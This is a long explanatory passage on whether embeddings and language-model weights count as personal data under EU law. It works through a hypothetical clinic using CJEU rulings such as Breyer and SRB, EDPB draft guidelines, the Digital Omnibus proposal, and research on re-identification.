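# When Embeddings and Model Weights Count as Personal Data

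## What embeddings and weights are, and why their legal status matters

In European Union law, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, sets the conditions on which companies, public bodies and others may collect, keep and share such data. Familiar examples include customer files, medical records and photographs. Machine-learning systems compute long lists of numbers from such material and store them. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents one input, such as a letter, a face or the user of a website. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Nobody can read a name or a diagnosis off either list by looking at it, but regulators and scholars disagree, most openly about weights, on whether the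 lists are personal data.

### From a letter or a face to a vector

A model called an encoder computes an embedding. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes the steps for text. The encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its layers then compute a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and adjust it based on the surrounding tokens, so "discharge" gets different numbers in a letter about a wound than in a letter about going home from hospital. Finally, pooling combines the token vectors into one, often by averaging them. The resulting vector has the same length regardless of the length of the text, typically a few hundred to a few thousand numbers.

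A face encoder takes pixels as input instead of tokens. Its developers train it on several photographs of each of many people, until photographs of the same person produce nearly the same vector and photographs of different people produce vectors that are far apart. Lighting and pose then have little effect on the vector, so a street camera image can match a passport photograph even though few of their pixels are the same.

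The idea of representing similarity as closeness is older than neural networks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, trace it to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words found in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. The textbook includes a table of how often certain words occur near others in Wikipedia, and three of its columns are enough to show this pattern.

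| Word | Times near "computer" | Times near "data" | Times near "pie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 5 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 5 |

Each row is a vector of three numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For "cherry" and "strawberry", the top of the fraction is 442 × 60 = 26,520 and the bottom is 442.08 × 60, or about 26,525. The similarity is 0.9998, just below the maximum of 1. "Cherry" appears near "pie" seven times as often as "strawberry" does, but this doesn't affect the result because the cosine compares only the vectors' directions. For "cherry" and "information", the top is 40,716 and the bottom is about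 2.29 million, which gives 0.018. The similarity between "digital" and "information" is 0.996.

Modern encoders get their numbers from training instead of counting neighbours, and no entry has a label such as "near pie". The geometry works the same way, but what counts as similar depends on what the developers trained the encoder to do. As Baidya points out, a model that places paraphrases together will not necessarily place a question close to its correct answer. Developers build face encoders to tell people apart, whereas a text encoder groups letters by subject and will place one patient's letters together only so far as their contents are similar.

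A vector database stores embeddings and, given a new one, finds the stored ones nearest to it. *HARMONY* (2025), a paper on spreading such databases over many machines, says a search must finish within milliseconds, which is too little time to check every entry. As *HARMONY* and Baidya both describe, the database therefore keeps an index, such as a graph that links each vector to some of its neighbours, so that a search can follow the links towards the right region. Other indexes sort vectors into buckets and search only a few of them, or compress each vector into a short code, which loses some precision. The search very probably returns the true nearest neighbours, but this is not guaranteed.

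Encoders can process only a limited amount of text at once, so operators cut long documents into chunks, often overlapping ones, and a single letter may become several vectors. The database usually stores other material with each vector, typically the passage it came from, so that a search returns something a person can read. In a common arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, a language model then uses that passage to write an answer. If the stored passages contain patients' names, the database holds personal data, whatever the legal status of the vectors themselves. It is harder to decide whether a database holds personal data when it stores the vectors without their text.

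### How training sets the weights

A neural network consists of small computing units, each of which takes in a list of values, multiplies them by its weights and puts out a single number. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, the newer draft of their textbook, compare the training of a language model to a guessing game. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program compares this with the word that really came next and changes the weights so that the right word would have scored higher. For a single weight w the change is:

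new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss, a number that is large when the model gave the actual word a low probability. ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, and η is a small number that keeps the step short. Suppose the text reads "the patient has a history of epilepsy" and the model gave "epilepsy" a probability of 2 per cent. The program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability, then adjusts the same weights again for the next piece of text.

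Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers called biases, though people often call both "weights"). Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 37 for each parameter. That is far more text than the parameters could hold word for word, but they may still hold some of it. Researchers call the retention of particular training examples memorisation, and much of the legal dispute about weights is over how much models memorise.

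An embedding represents one input, while weights are the joint product of millions. If a clinic deletes the embedding of a letter about epilepsy, that representation of the letter is gone, apart from any backups and copies. No weight belongs to that letter alone. Each training adjustment also started from the weights left by earlier ones, so nobody can simply subtract the letter's share. Legally, it is usually clear whose letter an embedding came from, and the dispute is over how much of the letter anyone could recover. With weights, it is uncertain even whether they are about anyone in particular.

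Model weights can have consequences for a particular person. Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025), in *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an expert report for the Council of Europe's data protection committee, describe a German journalist who had covered criminal trials and found that a chatbot blamed him for the crimes. They attribute this to his name having appeared repeatedly near descriptions of those crimes, and they locate the association in the model's word vectors. A language model keeps a table of these vectors for its whole vocabulary, and many people call them embeddings too, which can cause confusion. But all the training text shaped that table, and it represents no single document, so for legal purposes it belongs with the weights. Such an association can also form in other parts of the network.

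In fine-tuning, a developer takes a trained model and continues training it on a smaller, chosen collection of data. The starting point is often an open-weight model, whose creator has published the weights so that anyone can run it. The difference between the published weights and the fine-tuned ones then comes entirely from training on the smaller collection, and anyone who has both sets of weights can compute it.

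### The GDPR's vocabulary

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...", whom it calls the data subject. A person may be identified directly or indirectly, by a name, a number, a location, or features of their physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. The full definitions are in *CHAPTER I*, an online copy of the GDPR's opening articles from Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD.

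That wording does not require the information to be legible. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) gives the example of JPEG and MP3 files, whose raw contents people can't read but which are personal data if they allow someone to be identified. The comparison holds only partly, because every computer has a program that turns a JPEG back into a picture, while no equally standard program turns an embedding back into text, although researchers have had some success at doing so. The fact that people can't read an embedding therefore doesn't settle whether it is personal data.

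Processing is almost anything one can do with personal data, including storing, consulting, disclosing and erasing it. The controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing, and it has most of the duties. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, as a payroll firm does for an employer.

Pseudonymised data is data that nobody can tie to a particular person without additional information, which the controller must keep separately and protect. A hospital that replaces names with codes and locks away the list of codes has pseudonymised its files. The files remain personal data for the hospital because it has the list. Anonymous data either does not relate to a person or relates to one whom nobody could identify by means reasonably likely to be used, and the GDPR does not apply to it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's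 data protection authorities, adopted its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July 2026 as a draft for consultation. Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another, a position based on rulings of the EU's Court of Justice.

Legislators may still change the definition. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment to Article 4(1) that the EU's data protection supervisor said would narrow it significantly. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP in October 2026, that the member states have agreed to keep the existing wording. Negotiations with the European Parliament had not begun by then.

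An organisation's duties under the GDPR depend on whether the embeddings or weights it holds count as personal data. If they do, it needs a legal basis for keeping or using them, and for health data it also needs one of the GDPR's special exemptions. People can ask what it holds about them and, in many circumstances, have it erased. The organisation must keep the data secure, report serious breaches and follow the GDPR's transfer rules before sending anything outside the EU. Nolte and colleagues explain that uploading, downloading, fine-tuning or sharing a model that counts as personal data would each be processing that needs justification. If the embeddings or weights are anonymous, none of these duties applies to them, and the holder may post them on a public website. However, the EDPB notes that anonymising personal data is itself processing and needs a legal basis.

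### A clinic and its letters

A hypothetical clinic in the EU has many years of letters about its patients. One is a letter to a family doctor about a 34-year-old teacher who has begun treatment for epilepsy. The clinic wants its staff to search the letters by meaning, so it runs each letter through an encoder and stores the embeddings with an outside database company. It sends the company no text or names. Each vector has a random code, and the clinic keeps the list that connects codes to letters. When a doctor types "seizures after a change of medication", the encoder turns the query into a vector, the company's database returns the codes of the nearest stored vectors, and the clinic's system fetches the letters.

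The clinic also fine-tunes an open-weight language model on the letters to help draft new ones. The model works well, and a university asks for a copy of the weights. Someone at the clinic suggests publishing them.

The letters themselves are personal data, including health data. The clinic is the controller because it decides what happens to them and why. The database company works on the clinic's instructions. According to the EDPB, a firm that processes data on another's behalf must take the other's perspective. If the vectors are personal data for the clinic, they are therefore personal data for the company too, even though the company has no list of codes and might consider them anonymous. The guidelines give the example of a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. They contrast this with a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records, not identifying in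 themselves, to a research institute that decides independently what to do with them. In that case, the test is whether the institute itself can identify the patients. The university in the clinic's case looks much more like the institute than the agency.

### The argument in four premises

The case for treating the clinic's numbers as personal data needs four premises:

1. The numbers carry information.
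2. That information relates to particular people.
3. Those people can be identified.
4. The holder has means of identifying them that are reasonably likely to be used.

If all four hold, the numbers are personal data in that holder's hands. The EDPB asks two questions, whether information relates to a natural person and whether that person is identified or identifiable. It helps to split these questions up because different evidence bears on each part. For example, laboratory results can show that a way of identifying someone exists without showing that a database company or a university would be likely to use it.

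The fourth premise also has an exception for people who are already identified. The test of reasonably likely means is for people who might be identified in future. If the clinic had stored each vector under the patient's name, the patient would already be identified and the test would be unnecessary.

Some version of the first premise must be true for the embeddings, or the search would not work, but they could carry a little information or a lot. A vector might reveal only that a letter concerns epilepsy, or it might reveal the teacher's age, job and name. The second premise seems easy to establish, since each vector comes from a letter about one patient. The third and fourth are easy to establish for the clinic, which has the list of codes, but much harder for a thief who has copied only the vectors.

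For the weights, the difficulty begins with the second premise. Nolte and colleagues report that the Hamburg and Danish data protection authorities have both concluded that large language models contain no personal data. The Danish authority compared them to statistical reports, which state conclusions about many people without describing any individual. Nolte and colleagues disagree, arguing that models memorise some of their training data. For the clinic, the question is whether the fine-tuned model has learned only how such letters are usually written, or also that this teacher has epilepsy.

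The fourth premise depends on who gets the weights. If only the university receives them, the clinic can assess what the university knows and could find out, but if the clinic publishes them, it has to consider anyone who might download a copy. The EDPB's list of people who may matter includes investigative journalists and cybercriminals, as well as the patient's colleagues and neighbours, who may already know most of what the letter leaves out.

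## The legal test: information about a person who can be identified

The clinic's vectors and weights are personal data only if they relate to a patient and someone could identify that patient. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of the GDPR binds national courts, has explained both conditions in rulings about an accountancy exam, website logs, lorries, online advertising, a fraud investigation and a failed bank. None of those cases involved a machine-learning model, so lawyers have to apply them to embeddings and weights by analogy.

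### What makes information relate to someone

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and wanted to see his marked script. In his case, the CJEU held in 2017 that information relates to a person when its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Nowak's answers showed what he knew, the examiners used them to judge his competence, and the mark affected his chances of entering the profession. The examiner's comments were personal data about both Nowak and the examiner, because they expressed the examiner's opinion of Nowak's answers.

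Purpose and effect matter most when information seems to be about a thing. The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 give the example of a house's value, which relates to the owner through its purpose if a tax office uses it to work out the owner's bill. A taxi firm may collect its cars' locations only to plan better routes, but the locations also show when each driver takes a break, so they relate to the drivers through their effect. The EDPB says a link by effect requires "a concrete possibility" that someone could treat the person differently as a result.

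The leading recent ruling is the CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) (*SRB*). The Single Resolution Board is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. It put Banco Popular Español under resolution in 2017 and later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had carried out a valuation for it. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, because the Resolution Board had not told them that Deloitte would see their comments. The EDPS found a breach, but the EU's General Court annulled that decision, partly because the EDPS had not examined the content, purpose and effect of the comments before concluding that they related to the people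 who wrote them.

The CJEU thought this examination unnecessary. A personal opinion, "as an expression of a person's thinking", is closely linked to the person who holds it, and nobody disputed that the comments were opinions. The court also pointed to the word "or" in its own formula, "content, purpose or effect", so an authority need not examine purpose and effect when content alone establishes the link.

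The clinic's letter about the teacher relates to her by its content, and if it contains the doctor's assessment of her condition, it relates to the doctor too. It is harder to tell whether vectors and weights relate to her, because any link is hidden. The EDPB accepts that information may relate to a person even if somebody has to process it to reveal the link. It applies this to statistics about a group, which may relate to an individual if a technique can recover facts about that individual from them. The Danish authority's comparison of language models to statistical reports therefore helps a model's owner only if nobody can recover facts about individuals from the model.

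### Identifying someone with other people's help

Recital 26, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, provides the test for whether a person is identifiable. The test covers every method of identification that the controller or "another person" is reasonably likely to use, given factors such as cost, time and available technology. The words "another person" caused years of dispute. If they mean anyone at all, a coded file is personal data for everybody as long as one person somewhere has the key.

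The CJEU first dealt with this at length in *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), under the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive with nearly the same wording. Breyer had visited websites run by German federal institutions. To guard against attacks, most of the sites recorded the page visited, any search terms, the time and the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet). Breyer's address was dynamic, meaning it changed with each connection, and only his internet provider knew which customer had used it at a given moment. He sued to stop the government from keeping his IP address.

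The German Federal Court of Justice described two schools of thought. On the "objective" view, the address was personal data for the government because the internet provider could name the customer. On the "relative" view, it was personal data for the provider but not for the government, which could not identify Breyer without disproportionate effort.

The CJEU began with the word "indirectly" in the definition. A person can be identifiable even if the data alone do not identify them, and someone else may hold the missing information. But combining the two must be a means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. This test is not met if the law prohibits the identification, or if it is practically impossible because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour, "so that the risk of identification appears in reality to be insignificant". German law barred the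 internet provider from giving the customer's name directly to the website operator. After a cyberattack, however, the operator could apparently go to the competent authority, which could get the name from the provider and bring a prosecution. The CJEU left the German court to verify this. If the legal route existed, the address was personal data for the operator.

The ruling partly supported each school. The court asked what the website operator itself could do to identify Breyer, as the relative view requires, but it included help the operator could get from the authorities and the internet provider. It did not require any sign that the government had ever tried or intended to identify him.

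#### Vehicle numbers and consent strings

The next case concerned data that start out describing an object. A German association of car-parts wholesalers wanted the lorry maker Scania to provide repair information in a form computers could process, along with the vehicle identification numbers of its lorries. Scania let independent businesses search its website by hand, using the last seven digits of a number they already had, but did not provide the numbers itself. The Cologne court hearing the dispute thought that such a number is not generally personal data.

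In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v Scania CV AB* (2023), the CJEU held that whether a vehicle identification number is personal data depends on who has it. By itself, the number identifies only a vehicle. But a registration certificate shows it next to a name and address, so it becomes personal data for anyone who reasonably has the means to connect it to a person. The CJEU left the Cologne court to decide whether the wholesalers had such means. If they did, the numbers were personal data for them and "indirectly" for the manufacturer that supplied them, even if the manufacturer could not have identified the owners. Where a company owned the lorry, the number might not relate to any individual.

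Scania still had to hand over the numbers because EU vehicle law required it, and a legal obligation is one of the GDPR's accepted grounds for processing personal data. When data counts as personal, the GDPR's conditions apply, but a holder can often meet them.

The data in the CJEU's *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024) look more like an embedding. IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, had designed a standard string of characters that records which uses of their data a person has agreed to. Websites and advertising firms share the string. One issue in the association's dispute with the Belgian data protection authority over its responsibilities was whether the string was personal data for an organisation that could not see its members' data or combine the string with anything else on its own.

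The CJEU held that the string is personal data in so far as someone can use reasonable means to link it to an identifier, such as the IP address of the user's device, and so identify the user. This holds even if making that link requires outside help. In *SRB*, the CJEU later explained that in both *Breyer* and *IAB Europe* the holder had legal means of getting the missing information from someone else. This reasoning did not depend on the data's format, so a string that means nothing to a human reader can be personal data if its holder has reasonable means of identifying the person it relates to.

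#### An unnamed scientist

On the same day in March 2024, the CJEU decided a case about a researcher who was identified from a press release that did not name her. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, had published the release about a fraud she was alleged to have committed. It described her as a promising young Greek scientist who had led more than 40 researchers on a project with a grant of about €1.1 million, at a university where her father worked. A German journalist identified her and published her name on Twitter. The researcher sued for damages.

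The General Court rejected her claim, reasoning that an average reader could not have identified her and that the journalist was an investigative specialist who already knew about her. The higher court disagreed in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024*, usually cited as *OC v Commission*. It reasoned that a court can't disregard journalists' abilities, because a press release is meant for them. People in her field could have recognised her from the combined details. Strangers could have used the funding agency's website, which described about 70 projects based in Greece and gave details such as the project manager, the host institution and the amount of funding. The court did not consider it a disproportionate effort to look through 70 entries and run a few more searches, especially since an accusation of fraud would tempt people to try.

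The court also held that the scientist did not have to show that anyone had actually identified her, only that she was identifiable. The journalist's success in identifying her did not by itself prove this, and the court still had to consider how much effort identification would take. When the case went back to the EU General Court, it ordered the Commission to pay her €50,000 (*OC v European Commission*, 2025).

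Someone could use similar detective work to identify the teacher from her letter. Suppose a recipient of the clinic's data learned only that a 34-year-old teacher there had recently begun treatment for epilepsy. A stranger might be unable to identify her, but a colleague who had noticed her absence from school might recognize her without searching.

### The relative approach in *SRB*

By 2025 the unresolved question was whether data that one party can link to a person with a key are personal data for everyone. The Resolution Board had separated the comments from their authors' names before sending them to Deloitte. Each comment carried a random 33-digit code, and only the Resolution Board could link the code to the author. Where several people had submitted the same comment, Deloitte received one copy and did not know how many had sent it.

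The EDPS argued that pseudonymised data remain personal data in everyone's hands simply because the key exists. In its pleading before the court, the EDPS (2025) relied on *IAB Europe*, where lack of access to the identifying information had not prevented a string from being personal data. It conceded that the words "does not preclude" pointed only to a provisional finding, but argued that this case started from data that were already personal for the Resolution Board. The EDPB intervened in support, warning that a controller could otherwise take data out of the law's reach by passing them to a firm without the key, and that firm could then publish them or send them abroad without restriction.

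The CJEU rejected this argument. It reasoned that pseudonymisation is a way of reducing risk and is not part of the definition of personal data. If the existence of a key always made data personal, the recital's references to cost, time and technology would be pointless. *OC v Commission* also supported the relative approach, because the court had examined whether the public could identify the person OLAF was accusing, even though OLAF already knew who it was. Finally, some duties, such as informing people about the use of their data, require the holder to know who those people are. The law can't impose those duties on someone who is "in no way in a position" to identify anyone.

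The same data can therefore be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. Deloitte could treat the comments as anonymous only if it could not undo the protective measures while it controlled the comments, and if those measures in fact prevented it from tracing the authors by other means, such as comparing the comments with other information. The court never decided whether Deloitte met these conditions. Stalla-Bourdillon notes in *Between nuance and caution* that the CJEU had not previously addressed the transfer of pseudonymised data to third parties, at least in these terms, so there is little earlier case law to show how strictly courts will apply the conditions.

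The requirement that protection work in practice matters a great deal for embeddings. The clinic's random codes hide which patient a vector belongs to, just as the Resolution Board's codes hid the authors. But if a recipient could reconstruct from the vector that the letter concerned a 34-year-old teacher, keeping the list of codes secret would protect her much less.

#### Why the sender still had to inform people

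The Resolution Board won the argument about the relative approach but lost on the duty to inform. EU law requires a controller to tell people, when it collects data from them, who will receive the data. The Resolution Board argued that this duty did not apply because the comments were not personal data for Deloitte, so Deloitte was not a recipient of personal data.

The CJEU judged the duty from the Resolution Board's own position when it collected the comments. No transfer had happened yet when people were filling in the form, so whether the Resolution Board had met its duty could not depend on what a later recipient might be able to do. The court also reasoned that people need to know who will receive their comments so that they can decide whether to submit them, and that where the processing rests on consent, the consent may be invalid without that information. The Resolution Board could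 identify every author, so the comments were personal data and it should have mentioned Deloitte. The CJEU set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back for a ruling on a separate complaint about the right to good administration.

If the clinic already plans to send vectors to a university when it collects information from patients, it must therefore name the university, or at least the category of recipient, in its privacy notice. This applies even if the clinic expects the vectors to be anonymous once they arrive.

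#### When passing data on makes them personal for the sender

The relative approach seems to leave a loophole. Suppose the university can't identify any patients from the vectors, so it treats the vectors as anonymous and passes them to an insurer that has its own records of the same people. The insurer can then identify the teacher, although neither the clinic nor the university told it her name.

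The CJEU closed this loophole with the rule from *Scania*. Data that are impersonal in the sender's hands become personal data for the recipient, and indirectly for the sender, when the recipient has means reasonably likely to identify the person. In *SRB* the court applied this to pseudonymised data that a recipient passes on. If "it cannot be ruled out" that the next holder has reasonable means of identification, such as comparing the data with its own records, the person counts as identifiable for that transfer and for what the next holder does afterwards. The university would need a legal basis for sending the vectors to the insurer, even if it had needed none for keeping them.

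"It cannot be ruled out" sounds like a much lower threshold than "reasonably likely", and the court did not explain how the two relate. The first phrase probably expresses caution about what unknown recipients might be able to do, because their means must still be reasonable. Even so, anyone who publishes a file will find it difficult to rely on the relative approach, because they can't list everyone who will download it.

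### How the EDPB reads the rulings

The EDPB argued against the relative approach in *SRB* but accepts it in the draft guidelines it adopted ten months later. It says an organisation should first work out for whom the data are meant to be anonymous. If the clinic wants anonymous data for its own use, its own ability to identify people counts. If it plans to give data to others for their independent use, it has to consider their ability to do so. It can normally leave out anyone who has no access to the data, no likely way of getting access and no meaningful connection with anyone who has it.

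In the EDPB's view, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context so that they can be treated differently. This does not require a name. On a street where many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs, "the person in a black suit who is walking a dog" may describe only one individual. Likewise, an advertising firm identifies a visitor when it recognises them by their browser settings and chooses adverts accordingly.

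The EDPB then lists five kinds of objective factor that help to decide whether a holder is likely to use a given means:

- the properties of the data, such as whether they are aggregated, how unique each record is and how precise the information is;
- the context in which the holder releases or uses them, including any effective and permanent limits on access;
- additional information that would identify people, and how likely the holder is to get it;
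- the cost and time needed to get that information;
- the technology available at the time, and developments that one can reasonably foresee.

A holder's means of identifying people include help it can buy. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company tests a dataset and finds that a technique would re-identify the people in it. Its business partner lacks the skill to use the technique but could easily hire someone who has it, so the technique counts among the partner's means. On this view, a hospital with no machine-learning specialists could not treat vectors as anonymous merely because its staff would not know how to invert them.

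The EDPB also warns against relying on a holder's lack of motive. Motives are hard to prove and may change, and people sometimes identify someone by accident or because outside circumstances force them to. But the EDPB does let an organisation consider the risks the holder would run by identifying people and what the identified data would be worth to the holder, because a valuable result can justify more effort.

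The EDPB starts from the assumption that people generally obey the law, so a prohibited means of identifying someone normally doesn't count. Evidence of a concrete risk can displace that assumption, such as weak enforcement, gains that outweigh the likely penalty, poor security or earlier breaches in comparable situations. In the EDPB's example, a media company gives a local authority data that only the company's internal records could tie to individuals. The data are anonymous for the authority, because it is bound by law and won't break into the company's servers. But the company's security is out of date, and hackers outside the law's reach have already attacked similar systems. They might also intercept the shared data, which would not be anonymous for them, so the company decides to improve its security before testing again.

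A contract counts for less than a statute because the parties can revise or ignore it. The EDPB therefore says a contractual promise should only supplement technical protection, and only if it is reliable, verifiable and enforceable. An agreement by the university never to re-identify the clinic's patients would help the clinic's case but would not by itself make the weights anonymous.

Anonymous data may also become personal again as techniques improve and more information about people becomes available, and the controller is then accountable for any processing of them. The EDPB recommends periodic checks. These are easier for a database on the clinic's own servers than for weights that thousands of strangers have downloaded, because the clinic can protect or delete the database but can't recall the weights. An organisation also can't rely on the risk of identification being low for the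 average patient. If the risk remains significant for some people in a dataset, the EDPB would treat the whole dataset as containing personal data.

### Where the draft is stricter than the court

In some places the guidelines go further than the rulings they rest on, most plainly on legal bans. In *Breyer*, *OC v Commission* and *SRB*, the CJEU said that a means is not reasonably likely to be used where the law prohibits identification, and it mentioned no exception for people who break the law. The EDPB answers that those cases involved parties who were properly subject to the rule of law. This reading is fair, because the court's underlying concern was whether the risk "appears in reality to be insignificant", and a prohibition does little to reduce the risk from criminals who ignore it. But a company that relied only on the court's words could reach a different answer from one that followed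 the EDPB.

The rule that the vectors are judged from the clinic's perspective, even when its database company holds them, is more open to challenge. The EDPB argues that the GDPR would fail in its purpose if controllers could escape their duties by outsourcing, but it cites no ruling that decides the point. In *SRB*, Deloitte was working for the Resolution Board under a contract, but the CJEU still accepted that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. The two positions are compatible if Deloitte decided how to handle the comments, and the court did refer to processing by Deloitte "under its control". But it did not rule on whether Deloitte was a processor. A database company could therefore argue that *SRB* frees it from duties towards people it can't identify, although the clinic would remain responsible for the vectors either way.

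The CJEU and the EDPB also differ on what it means to identify someone. In *Breyer*, the CJEU looked for a way to learn the visitor's identity through the authorities and the internet provider. It might not have needed one if telling visitors apart and treating them differently were enough, at least for the length of a single visit. But the recital mentions "singling out" as a means of identification, which supports the EDPB's view that it is enough. The difference matters for user embeddings because a shop can use a vector to recognise a returning customer and offer that customer a higher price without learning a name.

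The court may be closer to the EDPB on motive. In *OC v Commission* it relied on the curiosity that a fraud accusation would arouse, so motive can make identification more likely. The EDPB warns against assuming that data is safe because its holder has no interest in identifying anyone. Curiosity about a scandal is easier to predict than lasting indifference, which is a reason to treat the two differently, though an organisation that wants to call its data anonymous may find this one-sided.

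### The attempt to change the definition

The two sides in *SRB* have since continued their dispute in the debate over new legislation. The European Commission, which had supported the Resolution Board in court, proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, two months after the judgment. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as amending the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws to cut businesses' compliance costs.

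The proposal would have made the definition of personal data in Article 4(1) depend on who holds the information. Information would not be personal data for an entity that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a potential later recipient could identify them. The Commission would also have gained the power to set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain holders.

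The first part is close to *SRB*, but the sentence about later recipients departs from the case law. In *Scania* and *SRB*, the CJEU relied on recipients' ability to identify people to keep data within the scope of the GDPR. Read literally, the new wording might have let the university publish the clinic's vectors as anonymous data if it could not identify the patients itself, even if an insurer could. The Commission's defenders could reply that, because the wording says "potential", *Scania* still applies to actual transfers to a known recipient. If so, the amendment would have added little to existing law and left the meaning of "potential" open to dispute.

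In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS urged legislators to reject the new definition, saying it went well beyond the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also objected to letting the Commission decide what is no longer personal data after pseudonymisation, because such a decision would affect the scope of data protection law. Their criticism has particular force because the EDPB had already lost in *SRB* on whether pseudonymised data are always personal, and was defending the limits the court had placed on the relative approach.

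The member states sided with them on the definition. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their common position on 21 October 2026. It keeps the present wording, and White reports that it adds an amendment setting standards for pseudonymisation. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes this as a clarification. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, criticises other parts of the position for weakening data protection and opening up personal data for AI training.

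Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the proposed GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores politicians on their privacy record. Parliament and the member states had not begun negotiations as of October, and the wording of Article 4(1) can change only if both sides agree on the same text. Until then, the clinic must apply the existing definition as the CJEU interpreted it in *SRB*.

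## How easily people are re-identified, and at what cost

The legal test depends largely on how much time and money it would take to identify a person from unnamed data. Researchers have studied this for more than 25 years, at first with census tables and film ratings and lately with language models that search the web. A few ordinary facts are usually enough to distinguish one person from everyone else, and using them to identify that person now costs very little. The accuracy of these identifications varies enormously with the kind of data.

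### Counting in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the candidates into equal halves. About 33 halvings reduce 8 billion people to one:

log₂(8,000,000,000) ≈ 32.9

A fact that is true of a proportion p of people gives log₂(1/p) bits of identifying information. Sex gives about 1 bit. A full date of birth gives almost 15, because 80 years contain about 29,200 dates and log₂(29,200) ≈ 14.8. The year of birth alone gives 6.3.

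Finding one resident in a country of 330 million takes 28.3 bits. If every postcode area has 10,000 people, the postcode supplies 15 bits, and date of birth and sex bring the total to 30.8. That looks like more than enough, but bits describe averages, and some people will still share all three facts with a neighbour. Each of the other 9,999 people in a postcode has about one chance in 58,400 of matching a given person's birth date and sex. The chance that none of them does is:

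(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 0.84

So about 84 per cent of residents would be unique. The bits also add up only if the facts are independent. Once a searcher knows that someone is a midwife, learning that she is a woman adds almost no information.

Suppose the teacher in the clinic's letter lives in a city of 500,000, where one resident in 50 teaches and one in 2,000 begins treatment for epilepsy each year. Her age, sex and job leave about 62 candidates. With the epilepsy added, she is almost certainly the only person who fits. But a stranger can't look up who has epilepsy, so they still have about 62 candidates. A fact helps identify someone only if the searcher can compare it with information from another source.

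### The studies that set expectations

In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used the postcode, date of birth and sex of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, to find his medical record in a supposedly anonymous dataset. She later estimated from US census figures that the combination of these three facts is unique for 87 per cent of the population. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) still takes that result as its starting point.

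Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that people's tastes can identify them too. Netflix had published film ratings by about 500,000 unnamed subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. The two researchers scored each record by how well it matched a few ratings that an outsider might know, giving more weight to obscure films. Eight ratings and their dates were enough to pick out 99 per cent of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. They also linked records to public profiles on the film site IMDb.

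Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues did a similar study of movement in 2013. They used 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which showed each person's nearest antenna hour by hour. They drew random points, each a place and an hour, from each person's trace and counted how many traces contained all of them. Four points singled out 95 per cent of people.

Some scholars replied that such results hold only for small datasets. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, used three months of location data to estimate that four points would single out 93 per cent of people in a population of 60 million. The lower bound they could prove was only 22 per cent, so the higher figure depends heavily on their model. With five points the bound rises to 87 per cent, which answers the objection much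 better.

#### A match may be the wrong person

Companies and statisticians who work on releasing data safely raised a more serious objection, that a record may be unique in a dataset and still belong to someone other than the person it seems to fit. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, illustrate this with a health insurer that publishes 1,000 unnamed records from its 100,000 customers in California. An employer finds exactly one that matches an employee's birth date, sex, postcode and breast cancer diagnosis. The insurer can answer that the record might belong to one of the 99,000 customers it left out. If the employer doesn't know who insures the employee, the record might belong to anyone in California.

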